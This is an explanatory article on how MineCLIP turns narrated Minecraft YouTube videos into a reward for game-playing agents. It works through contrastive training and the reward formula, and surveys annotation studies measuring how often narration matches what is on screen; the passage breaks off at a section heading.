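# Misspecified rewards from loosely synchronized narration and video

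## How narrated video is turned into a reward

A reward model is a learned function that scores an artificial agent's behaviour, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with higher scores. Researchers have built several such models for game agents and robots from narrated footage, meaning video whose only text label is the speech recorded with it, such as how-to videos or game sessions with commentary. Narrated footage is cheap and plentiful. But people who film themselves also talk before or after they act, about other things, and to entertain, so a reward model that learns from their speech may reward behaviour its designers did not want.

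*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a reward model, MineCLIP, for programs that play Minecraft, a video game in which players roam a world of blocks, gather materials and build. When a program is given the instruction "shear a sheep", MineCLIP measures at every step how well the last 16 frames of the player's view match the phrase, and rewards the program accordingly. A diagram in the paper shows a snippet of play beside the words "Shear sheep to obtain wool", with a match of 0.95. MineCLIP learned what shearing looks like from YouTube videos, which pair footage of people playing with whatever they were saying at the time.

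### Why anyone would learn a reward

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step $t$ it receives an observation (in Minecraft, mainly the picture on the screen), chooses an action, and collects a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return over an episode of $T$ steps:

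$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Fan and colleagues used a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and limits how far the policy moves in one update. Because the algorithm contains nothing about sheep or wool, it will optimize the wrong rewards just as effectively as the right ones.

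A sparse reward arrives once, when the task is done. For shearing, it is easy to specify because the game records whether the player has obtained wool. But it is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent moves more or less at random and must find a sheep, get within reach and use the shears before it receives any signal. With a sparse reward alone, Fan and colleagues' agents had a success rate of zero at shearing. Discounting adds to the difficulty. At their setting of $\gamma = 0.99$ and the game's usual 20 steps per second, a reward half a minute away counts for about a quarter of one percent of its undiscounted value.

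A dense reward arrives at every step and so tells the agent whether it is getting warmer. Fan and colleagues wrote some by hand for comparison. The one for milking a cow, which the sheep-shearing reward closely resembles, is

$$r_t = 10\,\max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0) + 200 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{milk collected})$$

where $d_t$ is the shortest distance to a cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the event in brackets happens and 0 otherwise. The agent earns a little for each new approach and a lot for the milk. The distance comes from a simulated range sensor with access to the true state of the game, which a player looking at the screen does not have.

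Even two lines of code per task add up over thousands of tasks. MineDojo, the simulator and task collection that accompanied MineCLIP, contains 1,581 tasks whose success a program can check and another 1,560 "creative" tasks for which no simple check exists, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. Fan and colleagues wrote dense rewards for only a small subset of the first group because of the effort involved. It is unclear how to write a reward for the haunted house, since no variable in the game records whether a house looks haunted.

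Language models have since taken over some of this work. In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a language model designs dense rewards for Minecraft using a description of the game, which includes details such as the 60 successive attack steps it typically takes to break one block. The claim that "nobody can write thousands of rewards" was about human labour in 2022 and is now outdated. But whether a person or a language model writes the reward, it still needs something in the game that it can measure.

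With MineCLIP, nobody has to write a reward function for each task. It takes any phrase and any snippet of video and returns a number that serves as the reward, so the same function is used for tasks involving sheep, oceans and carpets.

### From YouTube to 640,000 pairs

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, totaling 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. Automatic speech recognition produces transcripts with start and end times, but the collection also includes transcripts that uploaders supplied and ones that YouTube translated automatically from another language. The team dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, videos shorter than a minute and age-restricted videos. It also ran a toxicity detector over titles and descriptions, but none of these filters compares the speech with the picture.

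MineCLIP did not train on all 33 years. The appendix to the paper gives the procedure for cutting out training pairs, adapted from earlier work on video and text in which researchers deliberately let the two overlap only loosely:

1. Make a list of keywords, namely the creatures, blocks and items that exist in Minecraft.
2. Search the transcripts for these words, which yields 640,000 stretches of text.
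3. Extend each stretch at random until it is 16 to 77 tokens long. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and 77 is the most that the text encoder accepts.)
4. Pick a random moment between the start and end times of the matched text, and make it the centre of the video clip.
5. Extend the clip from that centre to a random length of 8 to 16 seconds.

The paper's main text refers simply to "16-second video snippets", so 16 seconds is better read as a maximum. Even at that length, the clips make up about 1 percent of the footage.

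The procedure pairs text with a clip from about the same time, but the two are less closely matched than "time-aligned" suggests. Narration in the collection averages about 127 words per minute, so a text of 77 tokens, perhaps 60 words, takes nearly half a minute to speak. The clip lasts 16 seconds at most, so some of the words may have been spoken outside it. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports that the automatic transcripts of these videos have overlapping time stamps, frequent recognition errors (especially in non-English videos) and no punctuation.

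Outsiders cannot inspect the exact pairs that MineCLIP learned from. The MineDojo team released a larger list of clips, sorted by keyword, on its code page. It tells users to sample from the list and extend the start and end times "as you like", which is "basically" what the team did. Jiang and colleagues put the released set at 13.8 million clips. Outsiders can therefore only estimate the quality of the original 640,000 pairs from other samples of the same material.

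### Contrastive training

MineCLIP is a video-language model, which means it places video clips and sentences in one space so that their similarity can be measured. An image encoder turns each of a clip's 16 frames into a list of 512 numbers, and an aggregator merges the 16 lists into one. Fan and colleagues built two versions of the aggregator, a plain average that discards the order of the frames and a small two-layer transformer that keeps it. A second encoder turns the transcript stretch into a list of the same length. The similarity score of a clip and a text is the cosine of the angle between their two lists. It is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

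Both encoders began as parts of CLIP, the image-and-text model that OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Fan and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of each encoder, along with the new parts on the video side. Much of MineCLIP's visual recognition therefore comes from ordinary captioned pictures, and training on YouTube speech adapts it to Minecraft.

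Contrastive training does the adjusting. It raises the similarity of clips and sentences that form a pair and lowers that of clips and sentences that do not. Take a batch of $B$ pairs, and write $v_i$ for the list of numbers that stands for clip $i$ and $t_i$ for the one that stands for its text, both scaled to length 1. The InfoNCE loss for clip $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i / \lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(v_i \cdot t_j / \lambda)}$$

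The product $v_i \cdot t_i$ is the similarity score of the clip and its own text. The denominator sums over all $B$ texts in the batch, including the clip's own, so the fraction is that text's share of the total. The temperature $\lambda$ is a small positive number, and the smaller it is, the more a slight lead in similarity increases a text's share. The exponential makes every term positive, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when the share is large. If all texts score alike, the loss is $\log B$, or about 4.2 for a batch of 64. If the share is 1, the loss is zero. A second loss compares each text with all the clips in the batch in the same way, and training lowers the sum of the two losses.

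MineCLIP was trained on eight processors, each handling 64 clip-text pairs at a time. Each clip was therefore compared with 63 wrong texts, or with as many as 511 if the processors shared theirs. The wrong texts did not have to be collected separately, because they were the texts paired with other clips.

So the loss is a matching quiz in which the recorded pairing is always the correct answer. What does a model learn if it becomes perfect at the quiz? *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, contains the derivation. The best possible value of the exponential term is proportional to

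$$\frac{p(\text{text} \mid \text{clip})}{p(\text{text})}$$

that is, to how much more probable the words become once one knows the picture. (The original derivation concerns any two kinds of data; text and clip are MineCLIP's.) *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), where InfoNCE is still the standard contrastive objective, likewise describes the task as telling samples that occur together from samples that do not.

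Words can occur alongside footage without describing it. If players tend to mention sheep while they stand in a green field, the green field raises the score for "sheep", whether or not a sheep is present. The loss also treats the narration recorded with each clip as that clip's one correct match in the batch, even when the words describe nothing on the screen.

### From similarity score to reward

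When the agent plays, MineCLIP's weights stay fixed. The text encoder processes the task phrase once. At each step the video encoder processes the agent's latest 16 frames, and the model compares the result with the task phrase and also with a set of other phrases. For "shear a sheep" the others may include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". A softmax, the same fraction as in the training loss, turns the similarity scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let $P$ be the probability of the task phrase and $N$ the number of phrases, the task phrase included. Then the reward is

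$$r = \max\left(P - \tfrac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

The term $1/N$ is the score that blind guessing would give the task phrase. The agent gets a reward only when the phrase scores higher than that, so that weak and uncertain matches go unrewarded.

The example below shows how this behaves, using invented similarity scores and $N = 4$, so that $1/N = 0.25$. It multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, as CLIP does with cosine similarities according to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023).

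| What the last 16 frames show | "shear a sheep" | "hunt a sheep" | "milk a cow" | "hunt a cow" | $P$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shears on a sheep | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A cow close by | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Grass and sky | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

For the first row, subtracting the highest score from each of the four and multiplying the differences by 100 gives 0, −1, −3 and −4. Their exponentials are 1, 0.37, 0.05 and 0.02, which sum to about 1.44. The task phrase's share is 1/1.44, or about 0.70, so the reward is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45.

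In the last row, grass and sky match none of the phrases well, but "shear a sheep" is the closest, so the agent receives almost as much reward as it does for shearing. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a snippet that resembles none of the phrases can still receive a high reward if the target phrase scores above the others. Small errors also matter. If the first row's score for "shear a sheep" had been 0.31 instead of 0.30, the reward would have been 0.61. Any habit of YouTube speakers that shifts a similarity score by a hundredth can shift the reward by a third.

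Fan and colleagues used a second formula for tasks about stationary things, such as finding a portal. It sets the reward to the change in probability from one step to the next, $r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$, so an agent has to keep improving its view to keep receiving reward. They also added a bonus for completion in tasks whose success a program can check. In the creative tasks, MineCLIP was the only source of reward.

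The reward model has more influence on training than the formulas suggest, because the agent also imitates its own best episodes, which the system stores in a buffer. An episode enters the buffer if it succeeded or if its total reward is far enough above the buffer's average (two standard deviations, for the animal tasks). The agent can therefore learn to copy an episode that failed at the task but scored well, though the system draws on such episodes less often than on successes. An error in the reward can thus affect the agent twice, first through the reward itself and again through imitation.

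### Sixteen frames in training and in play

MineCLIP takes 16 frames as input in both training and play, but the frames span much less time in play. In training, Fan and colleagues sampled them uniformly from clips of 8 to 16 seconds, so neighbouring frames are roughly half a second to a second apart. In play, the frames are consecutive. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which applies MineCLIP to MineDojo tasks with the same sliding window, equates one minute of play with 1,200 steps, so 16 frames last 0.8 seconds. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023), which builds an instruction-following agent on top of MineCLIP, also puts a 16-frame segment at less than a second. The video used to compute the reward is therefore ten to twenty times shorter than the training clips.

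Some Minecraft agents repeat each action for several frames, which would narrow the difference. The agent in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) repeats most actions for four frames. If MineCLIP received only every fourth frame, its window would cover 3.2 seconds, still well short of eight seconds. Fan and colleagues don't mention repeating actions this way.

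A clip of 8 to 16 seconds can show a player walking up to a sheep, taking out the shears and clipping it, so that a woolly animal becomes a bare one. Over 0.8 seconds, the frames are nearly identical. Shearing takes one click, so the 0.8-second window includes both the woolly and the bare sheep for less than a second, whereas a sheep can fill the window for as long as the agent keeps it in view. The score would therefore probably depend more on which things are in view than on what happens to them. Jiang and colleagues later observed something like this in MineCLIP, but loosely matched speech would produce the same symptom. Nobody seems to have separated the two causes by training MineCLIP on sub-second clips or by rewarding agents over ten-second windows.

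The long training clips help when narration and action are out of sync. If a player shears a sheep within four seconds of the clip's centre, the clip includes the shearing even if the narrator mentions it early or late. But the model also learns to associate the words with everything else in the clip, such as the walk across the field, the search through the inventory, and the sheep before anyone touches it. During play, the model applies this imprecise association to a fraction of a second of video at a time.

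The texts also differ, since each training text is at least 16 tokens of continuous speech, while the task phrase "shear a sheep" is three words.

### When the words do not describe the moment

Fan and colleagues write that an ideal reward function would return a high value when the behaviour in the video faithfully follows the description and a low value otherwise, and that optimizing the InfoNCE objective can achieve this. That is right if the text in each pair describes the clip, so the method depends on the assumption that words spoken at a moment describe that moment. This assumption can fail in three ways, and annotators have since measured, mainly in how-to videos, how often it does.

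*Timing offset* is the gap between when something is said and when it appears on screen. For example, a player says "right, let's shear this sheep", then opens a chest, looks for the shears and crosses a field. The player shears the sheep ten seconds later without speaking. The clip around the sentence therefore shows the inside of a chest instead of the shearing.

*Off-topic speech* is speech unrelated to what is on screen, such as greetings, stories, and advertising. For example, a player digging a tunnel might thank everyone who enjoyed last week's video about the sheep farm. The keyword filter lets this sentence into the training set because it contains the word "sheep". The filter checks whether the speaker mentions something that exists in Minecraft, but not whether that thing is on screen.

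*Performative narration* is speech chosen for its effect on an audience, so what gets said depends on how striking or amusing a moment is. For example, a player might shear thirty sheep while making small talk, then shout when one wanders into lava. The shout is accurate and perfectly timed, but the narration is a biased sample of the play because the player describes the accident and not the ordinary shearing. A model trained on the narration therefore learns from data in which accidents make up a far larger share of the mentions of sheep than they do of normal Minecraft play. Better synchronization would completely fix a timing offset, but not this bias.

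Any of these flaws can lead to *reward misspecification*, a difference between the behaviour that is rewarded and the behaviour the designer wants. A *false positive reward* is one given for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, as when an agent keeps getting reward for circling a sheep without using its shears. A *false negative reward* is one withheld from behaviour that does fulfil the instruction, as when an agent gets no reward for shearing a sheep at dusk, in a kind of scene that players rarely talk over.

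The flaws need not have this effect. Random mismatches may largely cancel out over 640,000 pairs, and agents under MineCLIP's reward did learn several of their tasks. Misspecification can also come from sources other than the narration, such as the short window, the choice of competing phrases, and the *domain gap*, which is the difference in appearance or behaviour between the training videos and the agent's environment. Fan and colleagues encountered a form of domain gap when their half-trained agents jerked the camera about. The video looked so unlike smooth human play that the quality of the reward dropped markedly, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes of action. An agent's misbehaviour under a reward learned from narration is therefore weak evidence that the narration is at fault, especially since reward models trained without narration also make errors.

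## What annotators and media researchers found in narrated footage

MineCLIP learned from game videos, but most counts of how often speech matches the picture come from how-to videos. Researchers who study game videos have described what players talk about but have counted very little.

### A spot check of 400 clips

The best-studied narrated footage is HowTo100M, a collection of 1.22 million how-to videos from YouTube that would take 15 years to watch. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built it from tasks listed on WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They kept 23,611 tasks that involve physical work, such as pruning a tree, and dropped those with little to see, such as ending a toxic relationship. They then searched YouTube for "how to" plus each task's name and took videos with English subtitles from the first 200 results. They discarded videos with fewer than 100 views, a cut-off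 Fan and colleagues later used for Minecraft.

Even this search returns a mix of video types. The team labelled 100 randomly chosen videos and found that 71 were instructional, 12 were vlogs (video diaries) and 7 were product reviews or advertisements.

The pairing is simpler than MineCLIP's. Each subtitle line is matched with the few seconds of video that accompany it, which yields 136 million pairs. The average clip lasts four seconds, and the average line has four words, not counting very common ones such as "the".

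Miech and colleagues inspected 400 random pairs of clips and text. In 51 percent of them, at least one object or action mentioned in the text was visible in the clip. The margin of error for 400 pairs is about 5 percentage points, so "about half" is a fair summary. But the test is easy to pass, because the object only has to be mentioned and visible. If a cook says that her sister hates onions and there is an onion on the chopping board, the pair passes.

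The next paper to use the figure, *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Laptev and colleagues, 2019), changed its meaning slightly by reporting that around 50 percent of the pairs are not aligned. That could suggest that the other half are aligned, but the spot check had shown only that something mentioned in the narration was visible.

### Ten hours of cooking, sentence by sentence

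In *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022) annotated every sentence in 80 random videos, 10 hours in all, from the food and entertaining part of HowTo100M. They called the annotated set HTM-Align.

Before annotation, the team used software to remove videos that were probably not in English, delete repeated text from the subtitles, and restore punctuation so that fragments became whole sentences. Annotators then decided whether each sentence was alignable, meaning that it describes something visible at any point in the video, not necessarily when the speaker says it. They moved the start and end times of alignable sentences to cover the footage described and left the other sentences' times unchanged.

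About 30 percent of the sentences were alignable, and only 15 percent were well aligned as spoken. The average video in the sample lasts seven and a half minutes and contains 61 sentences. Of these, 17 describe something visible at some point in the video, and about nine of those 17 are spoken at roughly the right time. The other 44 describe nothing visible.

(The paper also gives totals of 49,000 sentences examined and 13,000 aligned. These are probably ten times too high, since 80 videos with 61 sentences each make 4,880, and 49,000 sentences in 10 hours would be more than one per second.)

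Han and colleagues sort the problems into three types:

- **Unrelated speech.** Most sentences do not correspond to anything in the picture. Some are greetings and chat, but the category also covers speech that is very much about the cooking, such as how the dish tastes or what will happen if the oven is too hot.
- **Offset.** The speaker describes a step before or after doing it.
- **Different order.** The speaker mentions steps in one order and carries them out in another.

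The third type is harder to repair than the second. If a cook always spoke ten seconds early, shifting the transcript by ten seconds would fix the mismatch. If the delay varied but the order stayed the same, software could still stretch and squeeze the transcript until it fit. Neither method works when the cook mentions steps out of order, as in "this goes in the oven, but first let me grease the tin." Ko, Choi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* that such reversals are common in videos with long sequences of clips and captions.

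People who make how-to videos have good reasons for mismatches between narration and footage. Miech and colleagues point out that speakers may leave a step unmentioned because viewers can see it, or mention a step without showing it because words are enough. Ko and colleagues give an example of a step that is mentioned but not shown: the narrator says to select the correct program, and the video never shows anyone doing it.

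A model may learn little even from a well-timed sentence. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists speech-recognition errors and ambiguous pronouns as further problems. For example, "Now just fold it over" matches the picture but does not name the dough. Pronouns may matter more in Minecraft because of MineCLIP's keyword filter. A player who can see a sheep can say "and we just click on him", but a player still looking for one has to say "sheep". The filter may therefore favour moments when the thing being named is not yet on screen, though nobody seems to have checked this.

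### Why one check found 51 percent and the other 15

The 51 percent figure is best compared with the 15 percent figure, because both concern what is visible around the time the words are spoken. The 30 percent figure counts a match anywhere in the video, which should be much easier to achieve, yet it is still well below 51 percent.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the footage had to show. The spot check required only one mentioned object to be visible, while HTM-Align required the footage to show what the sentence describes. The remark about the sister and the onion passes only the first test. The samples also differ, since the spot check used four-second subtitle fragments from all twelve of HowTo100M's categories, while HTM-Align used full sentences from one. Applying both tests to the same clips would show how much each difference contributes.

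The 51 percent figure is more relevant to teaching a model what objects look like, since the model needs onions in view when people mention onions. For actions such as chopping, which need to be visible when people describe them, the 15 percent figure is closer to the relevant measure. If Minecraft commentary has a similar gap, a model trained on it would get more evidence about what sheep look like than about shearing, the action requested in "Shear a sheep". That would fit the observation by Jiang and colleagues that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target is in the frame.

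The 15 percent figure comes from only 80 videos about food. The paper does not define how much overlap counts as "well aligned," and it does not report how often two annotators would agree or how many seconds early or late the other alignable sentences were. Li and colleagues still use the 30 and 15 percent figures to describe how-to narration in general.

Some of the measured offset may come from caption timing rather than from the speakers. Hessel, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Instructional Videos*, found that the time when YouTube's automatic captions scroll on the screen often differs significantly from when the speaker said the words. HowTo100M takes its clip times from those caption lines. Better speech recognition can fix this error, but not the offset that arises when a cook describes chopping before doing it.

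### Actions mentioned in vlogs

One other annotation large enough to compare is in *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (Ignat, Burdick and colleagues, 2019). The team collected 177 videos of people going through morning routines, cleaning and doing odd jobs from ten YouTube channels, which they chose because the speakers describe their actions in great detail.

A language parser pulled 14,769 possible actions out of the transcripts, such as "throw it into the washer". The team then cut the videos into clips of up to a minute. Because they had noticed gaps of several seconds between speech and action, they extended each clip so that it ran from 15 seconds before the first action mentioned to 15 seconds after the last. Three paid annotators decided by majority vote whether each action was visible in its clip, and they judged 4,340 of the actions, or 29 percent, to be visible.

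The agreement with the 30 percent in HTM-Align is partly luck. The 71 percent that were not visible include phrases that are not actions, such as "found it helpful if you", which the parser picked up by mistake, and this makes the narration look worse than it is. Ignat and colleagues also made choices that make it look better. They selected talkative channels and discarded clips with little movement, which tend to show people sitting and describing a routine without acting it out.

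The annotators also often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.35, which the paper calls fair, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If three people watching the same clip cannot agree on whether an action is visible, the resulting percentage depends a good deal on how they are asked. The same could be true of HTM-Align.

### Football comments that arrive late

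A cook decides when to chop and when to talk, but a sports commentator has to respond to events as they happen, as does a video game player when a monster attacks. The best measurements of timing in seconds also come from sports commentary.

In *MatchTime*, Rao, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 football fans to correct the times of 3,267 comments on 49 matches. The fans watched the videos and moved each comment to the moment the event first appeared, ignoring replays. The original times ranged from 108 seconds too early to 152 seconds too late, with an average absolute error of 16.6 seconds. About 26 percent of the comments fell within a 10-second window around the event, and 60 percent within a 30-second window. A 16-second clip, MineCLIP's maximum, would therefore have included between 26 and 60 percent of the events.

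These comments, however, were typed for websites that cover matches in live text, so the delay includes the time it takes to write them. *Commentary Generation for Soccer Highlights* (2025) attributes the misalignment to both the delay in live descriptions and inaccurate time stamps. The figures therefore don't measure how late a person speaks, and a player narrating their own game surely comments sooner than someone typing about a football match.

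The pattern of the errors may carry over. The average error is 16.6 seconds when direction is ignored and 13.9 seconds when late comments count as positive and early ones as negative, so lateness accounts for roughly nine tenths of the total error. How-to speakers often announce a step in advance, but people commenting on events tend to talk about what has just happened. In a game, the picture may by then show the aftermath, such as the screen that appears after a player has died.

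The delay also varies from comment to comment. Rao and colleagues tried to correct the times automatically by matching the typed comments to a transcript of the spoken commentary. In the four matches they kept for testing, this moved the average offset from 10.2 seconds late to about one second early. But the average size of the error barely changed, from 13.9 to 13.75 seconds, because some comments were now too early and others too late. Adding a model trained on the fans' corrections reduced the average error to 6.9 seconds. *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning* (2026) still uses the resulting times instead of the originals.

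The counts in the table measure different things, so the percentages do not rank the kinds of footage by quality.

| Study | Footage | Items checked | What had to be true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miech and colleagues | How-to videos, all categories | 400 clips with subtitles | At least one thing mentioned is visible in the clip | 51% |
| Han and colleagues | 80 food videos | About 4,900 sentences | The sentence describes something visible anywhere in the video | 30% |
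| Han and colleagues | The same videos | The same sentences | It does so at about the time of speaking | 15% |
| Ignat and colleagues | 177 lifestyle vlogs | 14,769 phrases | The phrase is an action visible in the surrounding clip | 29% |
| Rao and colleagues | 49 football matches | 3,267 typed comments | The comment falls in a 10-second window around the event | 26% |

### What is known about Minecraft commentary

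Minecraft is missing from the table because nobody seems to have annotated its commentary sentence by sentence. The closest substitute is a description by Jiang and colleagues, who reviewed the MineDojo videos to clean them up. They show examples of irrelevant, mismatched and matched clips, with the relevant creatures and blocks marked in the screenshots and transcript. They write that most videos feature game content that does not help a model learn the basic concepts of the game. Even when the content is relevant, the words and the picture may differ in timing or substance, and they call the alignment "totally a catastrophe".

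They give no count for any of the three kinds. Their cleaned set keeps the top 50 percent of clips by estimated match, but they chose that cutoff, so it doesn't show how many clips were good. They also had a reason to look for faults, since they were offering a cleaner replacement. Their description of what goes wrong is credible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

They also mention a problem that the how-to studies hardly discuss. Within a few seconds, a player may chop down a tree and then switch to the inventory, the screen that lists what they are carrying. One sentence of narration is then paired with two quite different pictures.

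*Automated Let's Play Commentary* (Shah, Guzdial and Riedl, 2019), a much smaller study, looked at commentary directly. It used one 25-minute Minecraft video from each of three popular players. These were Let's Plays, in which people talk to an audience while playing a game. The researchers describe such commentary as often unrelated to the game. They paired each second of video with the sentence spoken at that time and trained a neural network to predict the sentence from the picture. The network's average error was 0.96 on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

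A better model with more data might have found connections that this network missed. The network received one frame at a time, without what the player had just said, and was trained on only 3,600 examples, many of them near-duplicates from neighbouring seconds.

Shah and colleagues grouped the frames and sentences by similarity. The largest groups contained talk about building, and one of the smallest contained opening screens, over which players introduce themselves and greet the audience. Similarly, in videos of the shooting game *Call of Duty*, Hessel and colleagues found that words such as "hey", "welcome" and "peace" helped predict how easily their model could locate where a caption belonged in a video.

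Greetings reliably occur with opening screens even though they do not describe them, and contrastive training rewards a model for learning this kind of association. Off-topic speech that regularly accompanies a particular kind of picture therefore may not average out over many videos like random noise. MineCLIP's keyword filter will have removed only some of these greetings.

### Talking for an audience

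Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018), in *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, say that players talk so much about things other than the game because they have to speak almost constantly to keep the audience engaged, and at times nothing is happening in the game to talk about. The Minecraft collection fits this explanation, since its speakers talk almost as fast as people in ordinary conversation, although chopping wood and digging tunnels give them little to discuss.

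After watching hours of footage by various players, Guzdial and colleagues distinguished four main types of commentary, listed here from most to least frequent:

1. **Reaction** relates in some way to what is happening on screen. When their character dies, players may restate what happened, explain why, or make light of it with a joke.
2. **Storytelling** is about events outside the game. The stories can be true or invented, prepared or made up on the spot.
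3. **Roleplay** means speaking as a character, sometimes for an entire video. It is much less frequent than the first two.
4. **ASMR** consists of whispered nonsense and mouth noises, meant to give listeners a pleasant, relaxing sensation.

The order is rough, and the paper gives no counts. It also reports that players shift between types and that their commentary changes with the game, the number of players and whether a live audience is taking part.

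Only the first type could regularly supply a usable description of the picture, and even there a joke may describe it badly, as when a player falls into lava and says, "Well, that went perfectly." Storytelling is off-topic speech in the sense used here, and for a model, roleplay often will be too, since a player in character as a medieval king may call a wooden hut a palace.

Another problem with reactions is that something has to provoke them. Players react to dying, finding diamonds and being ambushed, but much less to repetitive tasks such as digging dirt. This kind of performative narration also occurs outside games. Miech and colleagues remark that people generally make how-to videos to get as many views as possible, not to train a computer.

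What people choose to film and upload adds to the effect. Ignat and colleagues mention that searching YouTube for "drinking tea" mainly brings up unusual videos, such as dogs or birds drinking tea. Few people consider ordinary tea drinking worth filming, so the team searched instead for morning routines, where ordinary actions appear without being the main subject.

Performative narration has been described often enough to be believable, but hardly anyone has measured how common it is. None of the annotations above could have done so, because the annotators started with a sentence and checked whether the video showed what it described. Measuring performative narration requires listing everything that happens in the video and then checking which events the narrator mentions. In the earlier example of the sheep that wanders into lava, an annotation like HTM-Align would mark the player's shout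 as well aligned but would not record the thirty sheep the player sheared without mentioning them.

Games would be convenient for this count. A game can log every sheep sheared and every death as it happens, so researchers would only have to compare the log with the transcript. For kitchen footage, someone would have to list the events by hand.

### Narration made for the purpose

Some researchers avoid YouTube narration by arranging their own. For the EPIC-KITCHENS video collection, people wore head-mounted cameras while cooking at home, then watched their recordings and said aloud what they had been doing. Annotators then marked when each action began and ended. Ego4D is a far larger collection of everyday activities filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Annotators who were not present at the filming watch the video and pause it to write short sentences about what the camera wearer is doing.

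Both methods remove most off-topic speech, because the narrator's only job is to describe the video. They also reduce timing offsets, because the narrator isn't cooking while talking and the times can be set with the video paused. Narrators also have no audience to entertain, so they are about as likely to mention a repetitive action, such as another cut of the knife, as a striking event, such as a dropped plate.

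Ego-Exo4D shows that purpose-made narration can bring some of this back. It contains video of skilled activities such as cooking, dancing and repairing bicycles, recorded by head-worn and fixed cameras at the same time. Alongside plain descriptions of each action, it includes commentary by coaches and other experts on how well the person performs. Experts naturally talk about mistakes and good technique and skip what is merely adequate, so their comments are on topic but again cover only notable moments. Some participants also narrate while they act, and their speech can again fall out of sync with their actions.

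Purpose-made narration matches words to picture more closely, but there is far less of it. According to the comparison by Miech and colleagues, the original EPIC-KITCHENS had 55 hours of video and 40,000 descriptions, while HowTo100M had 134,000 hours and 136 million subtitle clips. They add that annotation by hand is subjective, and that annotators are often inconsistent when asked to describe a video. Purpose-made narration therefore also lacks a single correct description to aim for.

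### Can cooking stand in for Minecraft?

There is no count for Minecraft, and the 15 percent from HTM-Align may not apply to it, judging by the one comparison that covers both cooking and games. Hessel and colleagues trained a model on about 640,000 YouTube videos of all sorts and tested how well it could match speech to picture within a single video. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a clip with its own caption above a mismatched pair, so 50 is guessing.

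| Subject of the video | Score |
|---|---|
| Muffins | 76 |
| Vegetarian cuisine | 71 |
| Hotel suites | 71 |
| Sedans | 69 |
| Action figures | 64 |
| First-person shooters | 55 |
| RuneScape (an online role-playing game) | 54 |
| Dashcam recordings | 54 |

The model does well on cooking but barely better than guessing on the two kinds of game. Hessel and colleagues attribute this to players often talking about things unrelated to the game. Short delays are unlikely to be the main cause, because the ranking of subjects hardly changed when the team lengthened the segments from the usual five seconds to 10 and 30. If players were only speaking a few seconds early or late, longer segments should have narrowed the gap between games and the other subjects.

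However, the paper warns that a low score may only mean that this model failed where a better one would succeed. Its visual parts had learned from photographs and videos of human actions, which prepared them poorly for computer graphics. The test is also harder when a video looks much the same throughout. That may be why dashcam recordings, which show long stretches of road, score as low as games. A long Minecraft session underground would have the same problem, even if the player described every block.

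Across all the videos, scores also correlated only weakly (0.20) with whether annotators judged a video to be instructional. Videos of hotel rooms and cars, for example, are rarely instructional but score well, presumably because the speaker is showing the viewer something. By that reasoning, a tour of a finished Minecraft castle may have more in common with a hotel video than with a video of a shooting game. MineCLIP's training footage mixes tours, tutorials and people chatting while they dig, in unknown proportions.

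Even if Minecraft players talked exactly like cooks, the 15 percent figure from cooking videos would not apply to MineCLIP's data. It covers all sentences, whereas MineCLIP's keyword filter should have raised the share that match the video. MineCLIP's clips are also two to four times as long as the average HowTo100M clip, so they tolerate larger offsets between speech and action. Players' need to fill silence, however, lowers the share that match. Cooking videos can show which flaws to expect in narrated footage and that they are common, but not how common they are in Minecraft videos. Annotating a few hundred of the clips that the MineDojo team released, as Han and colleagues did with cooking videos, would provide a percentage.

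## Theory of how mismatched speech distorts a learned reward

Some mismatches between speech and video cancel out while others add up, so a count of mismatched sentences does not show how wrong the resulting reward is. Because contrastive training has a known optimum, one can distinguish these cases by calculating how each flaw in the narration shifts the score that a perfectly trained model would give. The worked cases below use invented numbers for illustration.

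### What contrastive training converges to

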